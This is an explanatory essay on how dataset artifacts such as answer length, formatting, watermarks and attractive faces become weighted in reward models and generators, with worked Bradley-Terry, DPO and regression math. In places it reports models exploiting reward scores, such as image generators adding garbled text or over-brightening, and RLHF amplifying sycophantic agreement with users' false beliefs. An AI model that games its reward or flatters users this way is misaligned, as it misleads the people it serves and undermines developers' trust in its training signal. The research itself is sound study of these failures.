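# How Dataset Artifacts Become Part of a Model's Concept of What Humans Want

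## What a dataset artifact is and how models are taught what people prefer

A dataset artifact is a pattern that comes from how someone made a dataset, and that predicts the labels without being what the labels should record. Chatbots pick up artifacts because developers teach them what people want partly through comparisons. A rater (a person or a model standing in for one) reads two answers to the same question and says which is better, and training then makes the chatbot's answers more like the preferred ones. Suppose the raters always pick the more accurate answer, and the accurate answers happen to be longer because the writers who knew more also wrote more. Those choices fit "accurate is better" and "longer is better" about equally well, so a model can learn either rule or a blend. If it learns that longer is better, it will score a padded answer above a short correct one.

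Answer length is a well-documented artifact. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the preferred answer was also the longer one in three datasets. The longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time where people had compared answers to open questions, 59.6% where upvotes on a technical forum had decided the winner, and 63.1% in a set of machine-written dialogues. These imbalances are small, but after standard training on the first dataset, the model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces), and only 2% of the rise in its training score came from better scores at a given length. The models were small for their time, but the pattern has lasted. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites reports of length-dependent scoring from the earliest uses of the method up to this year.

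### Artifacts, noise and real preferences

A dataset artifact is an attribute that helps predict a label but is irrelevant to what the label is meant to capture. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, counts an attribute a as an artifact for a label y when P(y | a) ≠ P(y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. By this test, length is an artifact if longer answers win 63% of comparisons, since an answer picked at random wins 50%. Accuracy and anything else that helps predict the winner would also qualify. Deciding which of these attributes are irrelevant requires a judgement about what the labels are for, which no statistic of the dataset can supply. *UNMASK* also distinguishes the artifacts present in the data from those a trained model relies on, which may be far fewer.

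Random labeling errors, such as misreadings and misclicks, are a different problem from artifacts. If one label in ten flips regardless of what the answers contain, the errors weaken the signal without favoring long or short answers, and a larger dataset averages them out. Some training methods account for such errors by assuming that a fixed percentage of labels is wrong. An artifact biases the labels in a consistent direction, so more data of the same kind only makes the estimate of that bias more precise. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified model in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. Part of the error after release shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the part caused by a change in the artifact does not.

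The possibility that people do want the feature is harder to rule out. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set and found that when only one of the two answers had list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. Readers seem to share much of this preference for lists, even though the imbalance looks like an artifact. When the researchers showed people pairs of answers that differed mainly in formatting, the people agreed with the trained models in about 85% of cases, the highest agreement for any of the five features studied.

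Many features are signs of quality only in some settings. Length is useful in a proof but not in an answer that gives a phone number. Agreeing with a user is correct if the user is right and flattery if the user is wrong. Politeness helps until it displaces the answer. Removing such a feature across the board therefore does damage. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of removing the preference for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to favour the longer response. In these cases the artifact is the blanket rule ("longer is better, whatever the question"), not necessarily the feature itself.

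### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Finally, they use the reward model to improve the language model's answers.

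A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The prediction depends only on the gap between them, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. If a short accurate answer A scores 1.2 and a vaguer answer B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the predicted chance that raters choose A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, which is 0.37 if the raters chose A and 1.17 if they chose B. It then adjusts the model so that chosen responses score higher and rejected ones lower.

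Now suppose B is the longer answer and the reward model adds 1.0 to its score for length. B's score rises to 1.4, the gap becomes −0.2, and A's predicted chance of being preferred falls to 45%, so the model now favors the vaguer answer. The formula doesn't distinguish the part of a score that came from content from the part that came from length. In the machine-written dialogues above, the longer answer was preferred 63.1% of the time. If a reward model's only input were which answer was longer, it would best fit those dialogues by scoring the longer answer about 0.54 higher in every pair.

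Developers can use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-n sampling, a simpler method, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest; the language model does not change. Both methods select for high scores, so a bonus for length that would rarely decide a single comparison can decide which of many candidates is chosen. As a baseline, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and kept the longest of eight answers. On the technical forum questions, a panel of model raters preferred that answer to an ordinary one 57% of the time. On the other two datasets, choosing the longest answer made no reliable difference, which is consistent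 with length being a fair sign of quality only in some settings.

The remaining route skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. It takes as a response's score

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y for prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near that copy. Put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, apply the same penalty as before, and training widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses. It is easy to think that this does away with the reward model. Lambert points out that DPO still fits one, inside the language model. An artifact in the pairs therefore has just as clear a way in, and it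 acts on the model that writes the answers with no scorer in between for anyone to inspect.

### Where artifacts get in

Artifacts can first enter a dataset when the candidate responses are produced, before any rater sees them. In the machine-written dialogues, the worse responses came from methods such as adding "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt. No human chose between the two responses, and this dataset has the strongest bias toward length. A newer practice takes the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a small one. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 both paired a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The difference in quality is real and useful, but every difference in phrasing between the two models also separates chosen responses from rejected ones.

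Reward models do pick up on authorship. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on a dataset with answers from 21 chatbots. Which chatbot had written an answer was among the strongest predictors of how the reward models handled a pair of answers, although the models were not given the chatbots' names. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is a statistical association. They did not test whether changing an answer's apparent author changed its score.

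Raters also introduce artifacts. Lambert lists several known ones: preferences for verbose answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs (sycophancy), and a tendency to judge answers by their opening words. Instructions to raters catch some of these but miss others, since few people writing a labelling guide think to forbid flattery. The way raters are recruited can introduce artifacts too. In a second dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did markedly worse on unseen choices by raters with at most a secondary education. These raters did not differ from the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them came from a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised a trait of the collection process. When the rater is itself a model, its biases also enter the labels.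 GPT-4, long a common choice, favours longer answers and answers that resemble its own.

Developers now have strong models write, filter and judge training answers, and for the first training step this material has largely replaced human writing. A habit that one model acquired from its raters can therefore reach the next model as ordinary text. People sometimes treat this as part of a larger worry that models trained repeatedly on their own output will collapse into sameness. Lambert thinks varied sources and strong quality filters can largely prevent that collapse, and he may well be right. But a quality filter may not catch a stylistic habit if the model doing the filtering shares it.

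### When an artifact is part of what a model has learned

We can test by experiment whether an artifact such as length or a watermark has become part of a model's concept of what humans want. If changing only the artifact changes the score or the output, the artifact has weight, and the size of the change is the artifact weight. If this keeps happening with prompts and situations unlike those in training, the artifact is part of the general rule the model applies, not just a memory of particular examples.

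The first half of this test uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one response that differ in a single feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. Correlations in ordinary data cannot isolate the effect of a feature such as length, because long answers also tend to contain more facts, lists and jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrite it back, so that both versions carried the marks of rewriting. The two versions can still differ in other ways. In their own example, a one-line answer about the benefits of exercise is made longer by adding a recommended 30 minutes a day and mentions of resistance training and the hormone cortisol. A reader who preferred the long version might have wanted the extra facts rather than the length.

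Researchers use distribution shift, a change between training and use after which an artifact may no longer accompany what people want, to test which of the two a model has learned. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) contains a very clean example. It starts from pairs in which exactly one response is safe and the same model wrote both, so authorship can't reveal which is safe. Each response also contains zero to eight small blue diamonds, with a different number in each. In training, the safe response usually has more diamonds. In one test it usually has fewer, and in another the response with more is chosen at random. A model that has learned to prefer safety will do equally well throughout, while one that has learned to prefer more diamonds will fail when the pattern reverses. Diamonds are clearly an artifact because people have no reason to want them in a response, unlike length, which people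 may sometimes want.

The same approach works for features that people do value. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) varies how closely truthfulness and instruction-following go together in the training sets. A special test set contains only pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, so a model can't use one quality as a stand-in for the other.

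A more direct check uses ties, which are preference pairs whose two responses are equally good and differ only in incidental features. For example, two answers might be equally safe, but one has three diamonds and the other has seven. The model should give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a gap of zero between their scores. Any consistent departure from zero comes from the artifact.

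### What people want, what raters choose, what the model scores highly

All of these tests compare the reward model's score with a standard. That standard can be what people want from an answer, such as truth or a solution to their problem, or it can be what raters choose when they compare two answers under someone's instructions and with limited time. The score predicts the raters' choices, and developers use it as a guide to what people want.

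Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how far reward-model scores diverge from human choices. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they had three people judge each of 100 counterfactual pairs. On average, responses with more of a feature got slightly fewer human votes (a correlation of −0.12) but clearly higher reward-model scores (+0.36).

For flattery, by contrast, the reward models and the judges favoured the flattering version at similar rates, although they often disagreed about particular pairs. This similarity is reassuring only if the votes are the right standard. If readers choose flattery and are worse informed for it, a reward model that copies their votes reproduces the problem. The definition that Moya and colleagues use assumes that changing an artifact leaves human preferences unchanged, but they also grant that an artifact can sway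 the people doing the rating. Both can be true only if "preferences" means what people want, which a dataset of votes does not record directly. Evidence of what people want has to come from elsewhere, such as a check on whether the flattering answer was true.

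## Watermarks and meme captions in image models

A watermark is easier to study than length or flattery because it occupies one corner of a picture, while length and flattery affect a whole answer. A researcher can erase the watermark or paste it elsewhere without changing the rest of the picture, which gives a nearly ideal counterfactual pair. Some of the clearest cases of a model learning an artifact come from pictures.

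### A tag on pictures of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories such as "car", "boat" and "horse". One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and draws a linear boundary between categories. The other was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. The network was much better overall, with a mean average precision (a score for ranking the right pictures first) of 72% against 60%. On horses, the two scored almost the same, 82% against 80%.

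Attribution maps suggested why. They highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag. Such maps can mislead, so the researchers tested this by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a sports car in a green meadow, it labeled the picture "horse". Erasing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

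A tag that appears on only a fifth of the horse pictures can still be strong evidence of a horse. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 5% of all pictures show horses, and that the tag appears on 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. A picture with the tag then has a 91% chance of showing a horse. A picture without it still has a 4% chance, barely below the original 5%, so the tag's absence is very weak evidence against a horse. Erasing the tag should therefore barely affect a classifier that has also learned what horses look like. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse without the tag, which means it had relied on little else in that picture.

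The benchmark could not reveal this, because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures. Nobody noticed the tags for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues call such behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

The neural network had learned to use the padding around pictures as evidence for "aeroplane". The software that prepared the pictures made them square by repeating the pixels at the border, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed. They had missed the artifact when looking through the maps by eye, and found it only after a clustering method sorted the maps into groups.

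Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector model learned the tag and the neural network did not. The Fisher vector design divides each picture into fixed zones, which makes a mark that always sits in the same zone easy to pick up. The neural network started with features learned from a larger and more varied collection, including pictures of zebras and sorrel horses, so the tag was less useful to it. Both explanations are plausible, but the two classifiers differed in so many ways that the comparison can't separate the two effects.

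### Watermarks in ImageNet

Training on ImageNet first may have protected the network from PASCAL's tag, but ImageNet has watermarks too. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) searched a network's attribution maps for groups of pictures that the network seemed to classify in unusual ways. One group of garbage truck pictures shared a watermark. The "carton" category had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle of the picture and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. Some mountain bike pictures had a grey border and a watermark.

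The Chinese watermarks affect many more categories than "carton", which at first seemed to be the main one. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) tested 20 popular networks on 998 ImageNet pictures, adding a random string of seven characters to each in four versions: Chinese, Latin, Hindi and numerals. The study measured how well each category's score separated the marked pictures from the clean ones. For Latin, Hindi and numerals, the most responsive categories were ones where writing belongs, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters produced a stronger response, in categories with no special connection to writing, among them "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 categories were sensitive to the Chinese characters.

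This sensitivity does not always produce wrong answers, since a category's score can shift without another category overtaking it. But Bykov and colleagues cite a test by Li and colleagues (2022) in which transparent Chinese watermarks lowered performance on ImageNet by 10.6% on average. Many developers adapt networks trained on ImageNet to their own tasks, so the sensitivity can carry over to products whose own data contain no watermarks.

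In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the same fault in models that, unlike those above, learn without category labels. One was CLIP, which learns by matching pictures from the web to their captions. CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original pictures to 80.5% when they added the logo to every picture.

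A classifier built on a medical version of CLIP to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays reached 88.6% accuracy overall (averaged over the two classes). But on scans from the smaller and more varied of its two sources, it flagged 40% of the COVID-free scans as positive. The underlying model had treated COVID scans as similar because of written annotations on the images.

These faults depend on how a model learns as well as on its data. Text in a picture often helps CLIP find the right caption, so training encourages CLIP to use it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching altered crops of the same picture. They relied on the truck and ignored the logo, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people and barely to the fish. When people in the picture no longer helped to tell one kind of fish from another, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%.

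Most of these drops are only a few points, but they can be much larger where the artifact accompanies nearly every example. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately added two artifacts to photographs of birds. A faint "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark matched the label 90% of the time, and the background (land or water) matched it 95% of the time. The resulting classifier was right 98.9% of the time on new pictures with the same pattern, but only 66.5% of the time on the combination of bird, background and watermark it handled worst.

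### Captions on cats

Image generators also learn watermarks, but for a different reason. In 2019 Janelle Shane wrote on her blog, AI Weirdness, about StyleGAN, an image generator from the chip company NVIDIA best known for realistic human faces. NVIDIA had also trained a version on LSUN Cat, a set of cat pictures from the internet. Some of the cats it generated had captions in white block letters, like those on internet memes, but the letters did not form words. Others had a misspelled version of what looked like a Shutterstock watermark. Many resembled Grumpy Cat, a single animal whose photograph had spread widely.

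Shane joked that StyleGAN took the lettering to be part of what a cat is, but the pictures don't show that much. StyleGAN trains its generator against a second network, which learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. If 2% of the real cat pictures had captions and the generator never drew any, the second network would learn to treat a caption as a sure sign of a real picture. The generator therefore best meets its training objective by drawing captions on about 2% of its cats.

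The horse classifier used its tag as evidence, so adding the tag changed its output from "car" to "horse". The cat generator, by contrast, was trained only on cat pictures, so nothing in its training required it to separate cats from the things that accompany them online. It correctly learned what pictures in LSUN Cat look like, but these differed slightly from the pictures of cats that people wanted.

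To test whether a generator associates captions with cats in particular, we would need to prompt it for a cat without a caption, or for another animal, and count the images that have captions. This was not possible with the cat version of StyleGAN, which did not accept text prompts. Later generators do, and one of them was the subject of a lawsuit over the watermarks in its images.

Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, puts a translucent grey banner with its name across every picture on its websites and removes it only for paying customers. It sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly because some generated pictures had imitations of that banner. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) spends about thirty pages on how such watermarks arise and whether users see them. Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*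 describes the threshold question as whether any user in the UK had ever received such a watermark from any version of the model. Stability objected that Getty had obtained its examples with "contrived" prompts.

Getty won narrowly on this point. The judge found trade mark infringement in what CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls specific and quite limited instances, all from early versions of the model. According to Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), the outcome depended on the model version, how users accessed it and the type of watermark. Getty's appeal, which went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, is about copyright.

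A court has found that a widely used image generator reproduced a stock-photo watermark, but the finding gives little evidence of how often this happens. Trade mark cases are also a poor way to count artifacts, because a watermark too smeared to read may come from the training data without infringing a trade mark.

### From "cat" to "preferred"

The models above had learned categories, similarities or the look of a dataset, not what people want. Image reward models are closer to the subject because they learn from people's choices between pictures. Aesthetic predictors are older, related models that rate a picture's appeal, usually without using the prompt.

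There is very little evidence on how these models score watermarked images, but it suggests that they penalize watermarks, even though stock photographs are well lit and professionally composed. *An End-to-End Solution for Effectively Demoting Watermarked Images in Image Search* (2019) cites earlier work in which an image-attractiveness model gave watermarked pictures lower scores than the originals. There is much better evidence for other incidental features, and the most thorough study concerns faces.

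Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had generated every face, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants then rated how attractive they found each face. Comparing only the two real photographs removes most differences in technical quality, and participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. This effect appeared even when the instructions asked about image fidelity, but it was larger when they asked for aesthetic preference.

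To see whether reward models had the same tendency, the researchers varied 40 attributes one at a time in 100 face pictures, producing 16,000 edited pictures. They tested five reward models trained on human choices and, for comparison, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor LAION-Aesthetics, which were not trained on such choices.

| Model | Learned from human choices between pictures | Attribute most strongly correlated with score | Correlation |
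|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Yes | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Yes | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Yes | Narrow eyes | −0.39 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | No | Blond hair | 0.37 |
| CLIP | No | Heavy makeup | −0.33 |

Several of these reward models started out as CLIP, which showed no such pattern, so their higher scores for attractive faces probably came from the human choices. ImageReward is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.30 for attractiveness. This may be because its raters' instructions stressed fidelity and matching the prompt, but one model is weak evidence. The aesthetic predictor gave higher scores to faces with pointy noses and earrings as well as blond hair, and Mannering and colleagues cite earlier work in which it scored pictures of women systematically higher than pictures of men.

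Editing a face to be more "attractive" surely changes several things at once, and the edits could also have improved the picture technically. The researchers therefore checked HPSv3 on unedited photographs, where its scores still correlated with attractiveness, though more weakly (0.35).

Like the preference for lists in chatbot answers, a preference for attractive faces may be real when people choose which picture they like, but it is an artifact when they judge which picture is sharper or more faithful to the prompt.

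One experiment avoids this difficulty by making the request explicit. The researchers gave image generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used a method called ReNO, which adjusts the random noise a generator starts from to raise a reward model's score, without changing the generator itself. With HPSv2.1 as the reward model, 20 steps of adjustment raised the average attractiveness of one generator's faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another's from 0.49 to 0.69. A separate model estimated attractiveness, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the first change is very large. The score is supposed to reflect how well a picture fits the prompt, but raising it made the faces more attractive when the prompt asked for unattractive ones.

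*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) used the same method and found that pictures became more sexualised as their scores rose. When the target was ImageReward or an HPS model, pictures of people of various ethnicities also converged on White subjects. Raters comparing two pictures of a doctor presumably did not intend to favour either change.

### Generators trained against image reward models

Adjusting the noise affects one picture at a time, but a generator trained against a reward model learns to reproduce that model's biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports this for inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. A generator trained with HPSv2 produced fillings that were too bright, too intricate and unnaturally vivid. PickScore favoured dim light, simple composition and muted colours. An expanded version, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), repeats both findings.

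Both reward models learned from people's choices but favor opposite levels of brightness, so they probably don't both reflect what people want. More likely, at least one reflects which pictures its developers happened to collect or whom they asked. The evidence is mostly visual inspection of sample pictures, though, and the strength of the effect varied with the generator. Even so, researchers now commonly suspect that generators can exploit brightness, contrast and saturation for a higher score, and *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) names all three as superficial features open to this kind of exploitation.

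The closest modern parallel to the cat captions comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people vote between pictures from competing generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million of those votes. During training, they slightly varied the pictures' brightness, contrast and colour so that the reward model would depend less on them. They then trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, to score well on the reward model.

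When the generator was trained only against the reward model, which had learned from millions of real votes, the score kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. Even at its best point, the trained generator did no better than the original. One AI judge preferred its pictures 51% of the time and another 42%. A second generator, Ideogram-4, was clearly worse after training, winning 27% and 29% of comparisons with its original version.

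The researchers then added rewards for including what the prompt asked for and, where the prompt was strict, for leaving out anything else. FLUX.2-dev's win rate rose to 64% with the first judge and 56% with the second. The researchers examined 205 of the improved generator's failures and found two recurring faults. It drifted toward photographic realism when the prompt had asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration, and it added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as strings of letters on a napkin.

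FLUX.2-dev began producing this text while it was being trained to get higher scores, whereas StyleGAN was only trained to copy a distribution. Ban and colleagues conclude that some reward models encourage the text. People may prefer pictures with real writing when the prompt calls for a sign or a poster, and the reward model may then give similar scores to anything that resembles letters, though this is a guess. Comparing the scores of otherwise identical pictures with and without garbled text would test this directly.

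Ideogram-4 showed no clear fault of this kind under the same combined rewards. But its training also included a separate reward for rendering requested text correctly, so the difference could come from either the generator or the extra reward. Each experiment used only one random seed, which is another reason not to conclude much from the difference.

### How common such cases are

Case reports are good evidence that something can happen. The edited car picture shows that a classifier with a respectable benchmark score can use a photographer's tag as evidence for a horse, and a larger sample would not make that more certain. But case reports are poor evidence of how often something happens, because people report the cases they find striking. Shane chose amusing cat pictures from a very large supply, Getty's lawyers were looking for watermarks, and Arena's researchers examined only pictures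 that had already failed.

Estimating how common artifacts are requires a sample chosen before anyone knows what it contains. Anders and colleagues came close to this when they inspected 63 randomly chosen ImageNet categories by hand, and they found suspected artifacts only sporadically. The true figure may be higher, because they judged subjectively what counted as an artifact and were looking for ones that a person could recognise. No comparable survey exists for image reward models. Mannering and colleagues tested five models systematically, but only on faces.

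Counting watermarks in the training data would not show whether a model had learned to rely on them either. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each handwritten digit, with 20% of that digit's examples coloured. They then tested each network on digits that all had its artifact colour. When the digit coloured in training was 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9, accuracy fell below 30%, and the networks tended to classify every test image as that digit. When it was 2 or 4, the networks had barely learned to use the colour, although it was just as common in their training data.

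## Theory: when training gives weight to an artifact

The experiment with coloured digits suggests that the weight an artifact gets depends on something besides its frequency. For simple models that score a response as a weighted sum of a few features, algebra is enough to work out much of what determines that weight.

### When raters favour the artifact

The most direct cause is a habit among the raters. Suppose they judge quality well but add a constant h to the log-odds of choosing a response that has the artifact over one that doesn't. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds, or the logarithm of p/(1 − p), equal the difference between the two responses' scores, so the habit has the same effect as adding h to the score of the response with the artifact. A reward model fitted to enough of these choices therefore gives the artifact a weight of h. With h = 0.5, the artifact wins 62% of comparisons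 between equally good responses. More data from the same raters doesn't shrink this weight. The choices look the same whether h reflects a careless habit or something people really want, so the reward model learns it as a preference either way.

A reward model can learn a habit that only some users have. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of medical experts who write their own prompts. They ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. Other users rarely see such answers, so the data contain little evidence of how they would rate them. A reward model with no information about who is rating can learn to favor jargon in general.

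Training a chatbot against the reward model can then make the artifact far more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this effect for agreement with a user's false beliefs. Standard reinforcement learning penalizes drift from the starting model. Under that penalty, the ideal model's probability for each response is the starting probability multiplied by e^(k × score), then rescaled. The constant k measures how hard training pushes for reward, and corresponds to 1/β in DPO. If the artifact is unrelated to quality, its odds rise by a factor of e^(kh). For example, if 20% of the starting model's responses have the artifact and h is 0.5, the share rises to 29% at k = 1 and to 65% at k = 4.

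Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(k × score) among the starting model's responses. Under weak pressure (small k), this requires responses with the trait to score higher on average. Under strong pressure (large k), the highest scores matter most, so a few very high-scoring flattering answers can increase flattery even if honest corrections score higher on average. The starting model's responses also have to vary in the trait, so if the model almost never agrees with a false belief, moderate pressure has little to amplify.

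### When quality is hard to judge

An artifact can also gain weight when raters have no such habit. A reward model has no direct measure of quality and must estimate it from the text, with some error. Let true quality q have variance 1, and let the model's reading of it be q plus independent noise of variance s². The artifact has variance 1 and correlation r with q. Now fit a weighted sum of the reading and the artifact to q itself, choosing the weights that give the smallest mean squared error:

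weight on the reading = (1 − r²) / (1 + s² − r²)

weight on the artifact = r·s² / (1 + s² − r²)

The target here is true quality, so no rater has rewarded the artifact. With r = 0.5, the results are:

| Noise variance s² | Weight on reading | Weight on artifact | Error using the reading alone | Error using both | Error using both after the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
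| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.34 |

When the reading is perfect, the artifact gets no weight, however useful it would be on its own. As the noise grows, the artifact supplies information that the reading lacks, so the best fit gives it more weight. At s² = 4, the artifact has more than twice the weight of the reading. Using the artifact helps as long as the correlation holds, cutting the error from 0.80 to 0.63. If the correlation reverses after release, the error rises to 1.34, which is worse than giving every response the same average score (an error of 1).

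More data does not help here either, because these are the weights that an unlimited sample would give. A more accurate measure of quality would help. The example therefore implies that reward models should rely most on style where they are worst at judging substance. *Freeze then Train* (2022) reached a related conclusion for networks with two linear layers, which is roughly that training reliably learns the features that matter only when they are less noisy than the artifact.

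### The theorem of Moya and colleagues

Moya and colleagues aim to show that preference training gives weight to artifacts under much broader conditions. They represent each response as a list of features, some causal (determining its true quality) and some spurious. For each preference pair, they subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen one's. DPO then becomes a logistic regression on these differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ordinary reward-model training in the same way, so the results apply there too.

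The simplest case has one causal feature, quality, and one artifact. For each pair, let x be the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let z be the same difference for the artifact. The result depends on five averages over the dataset: the means m_x and m_z, the mean squares V_x and V_z, and the overlap C, which is the mean of x times z.

Training begins with every pair at a predicted probability of 50%. Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of its own differences, so the first step changes the artifact's weight in proportion to m_z. If chosen responses have more of the artifact on average, its weight increases in that step.

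This early gain need not last. As the weights grow, pairs that the model already predicts correctly push less. To find where the pushes balance, Moya and colleagues assume that score gaps stay small and replace the logistic curve with a straight line, p ≈ 1/2 + gap/4. The line is accurate to within 0.02 for gaps of up to 1. Setting the average push to zero gives two equations for the changes in the weights, w_x for quality and w_z for the artifact:

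V_x·w_x + C·w_z = (2/β)·m_x

C·w_x + V_z·w_z = (2/β)·m_z

Solving them gives

w_z = (2/β) · (V_x·m_z − C·m_x) / (V_x·V_z − C²)

The paper calls the part that contains m_z "mean bias" and the part that contains m_x "correlation leakage". By its main theorem, which covers any number of features, the artifact's weight is "generically" nonzero if either m_z or C is nonzero. The exceptions occur when the two parts cancel exactly.

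Leakage has a minus sign in this formula, although the word suggests that credit for quality spills over onto the artifact. Suppose the artifact tends to accompany quality (C > 0), but chosen and rejected responses have equal amounts of it on average (m_z = 0). The formula then gives the artifact a negative weight. If better responses usually win and usually have more of the artifact, chosen responses should have more of it too, so equal amounts mean that something is counting against it.

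After release, if the causal features keep their averages, the training objective changes by approximately (β/2)·w_z times the change in m_z. The artifact's weight does no harm if the artifact still accompanies preferred responses as before, but performance falls if that pattern weakens or reverses. More training data removes only the part of the shortfall that comes from the distance between the weights learned from a finite sample and those that unlimited training data would give. That part shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The rest is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new conditions, which doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

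### A case in which the two parts cancel

The exceptions deserve more attention than the paper gives them, because they include the case that matters most: raters who judge on quality alone.

Take two responses that differ by d in quality and by a in the artifact. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight of w on quality and none on the artifact, the first response wins with probability of about 1/2 + wd/4. The chosen-minus-rejected difference in the artifact is a if the first response wins and −a if it loses, which averages to wda/2. Averaging over all pairs gives m_z = wC/2. The same steps for quality give m_x = wV_x/2. The numerator of the formula for w_z is then

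V_x·(wC/2) − C·(wV_x/2) = 0

For example, let w = 0.4, V_x = V_z = 1 and C = 0.5. The mean differences are then 0.2 for quality and 0.1 for the artifact. Winners have more of the artifact, and the artifact overlaps with quality, so both the theorem's conditions hold. But the two parts are 0.1 each, so the artifact gets zero weight.

The same result holds for any number of features. If Σ is the matrix of mean squares and overlaps, the vector of mean differences equals half of Σ times the true weights. Solving the equations recovers the true weights (divided by β), with zeros for every artifact. The result doesn't require small score gaps, because the full logistic loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the real ones, and the true weights produce that match. They are the only weights that do so if the features vary enough to separate their effects.

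In regression, an artifact that predicts the winner only because it accompanies quality adds no predictive power once the model includes quality, as in the top row of the table above. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) likewise proves that, in least squares, reliance on an artifact averages zero when there is no penalty on large weights and enough data to determine the weights.

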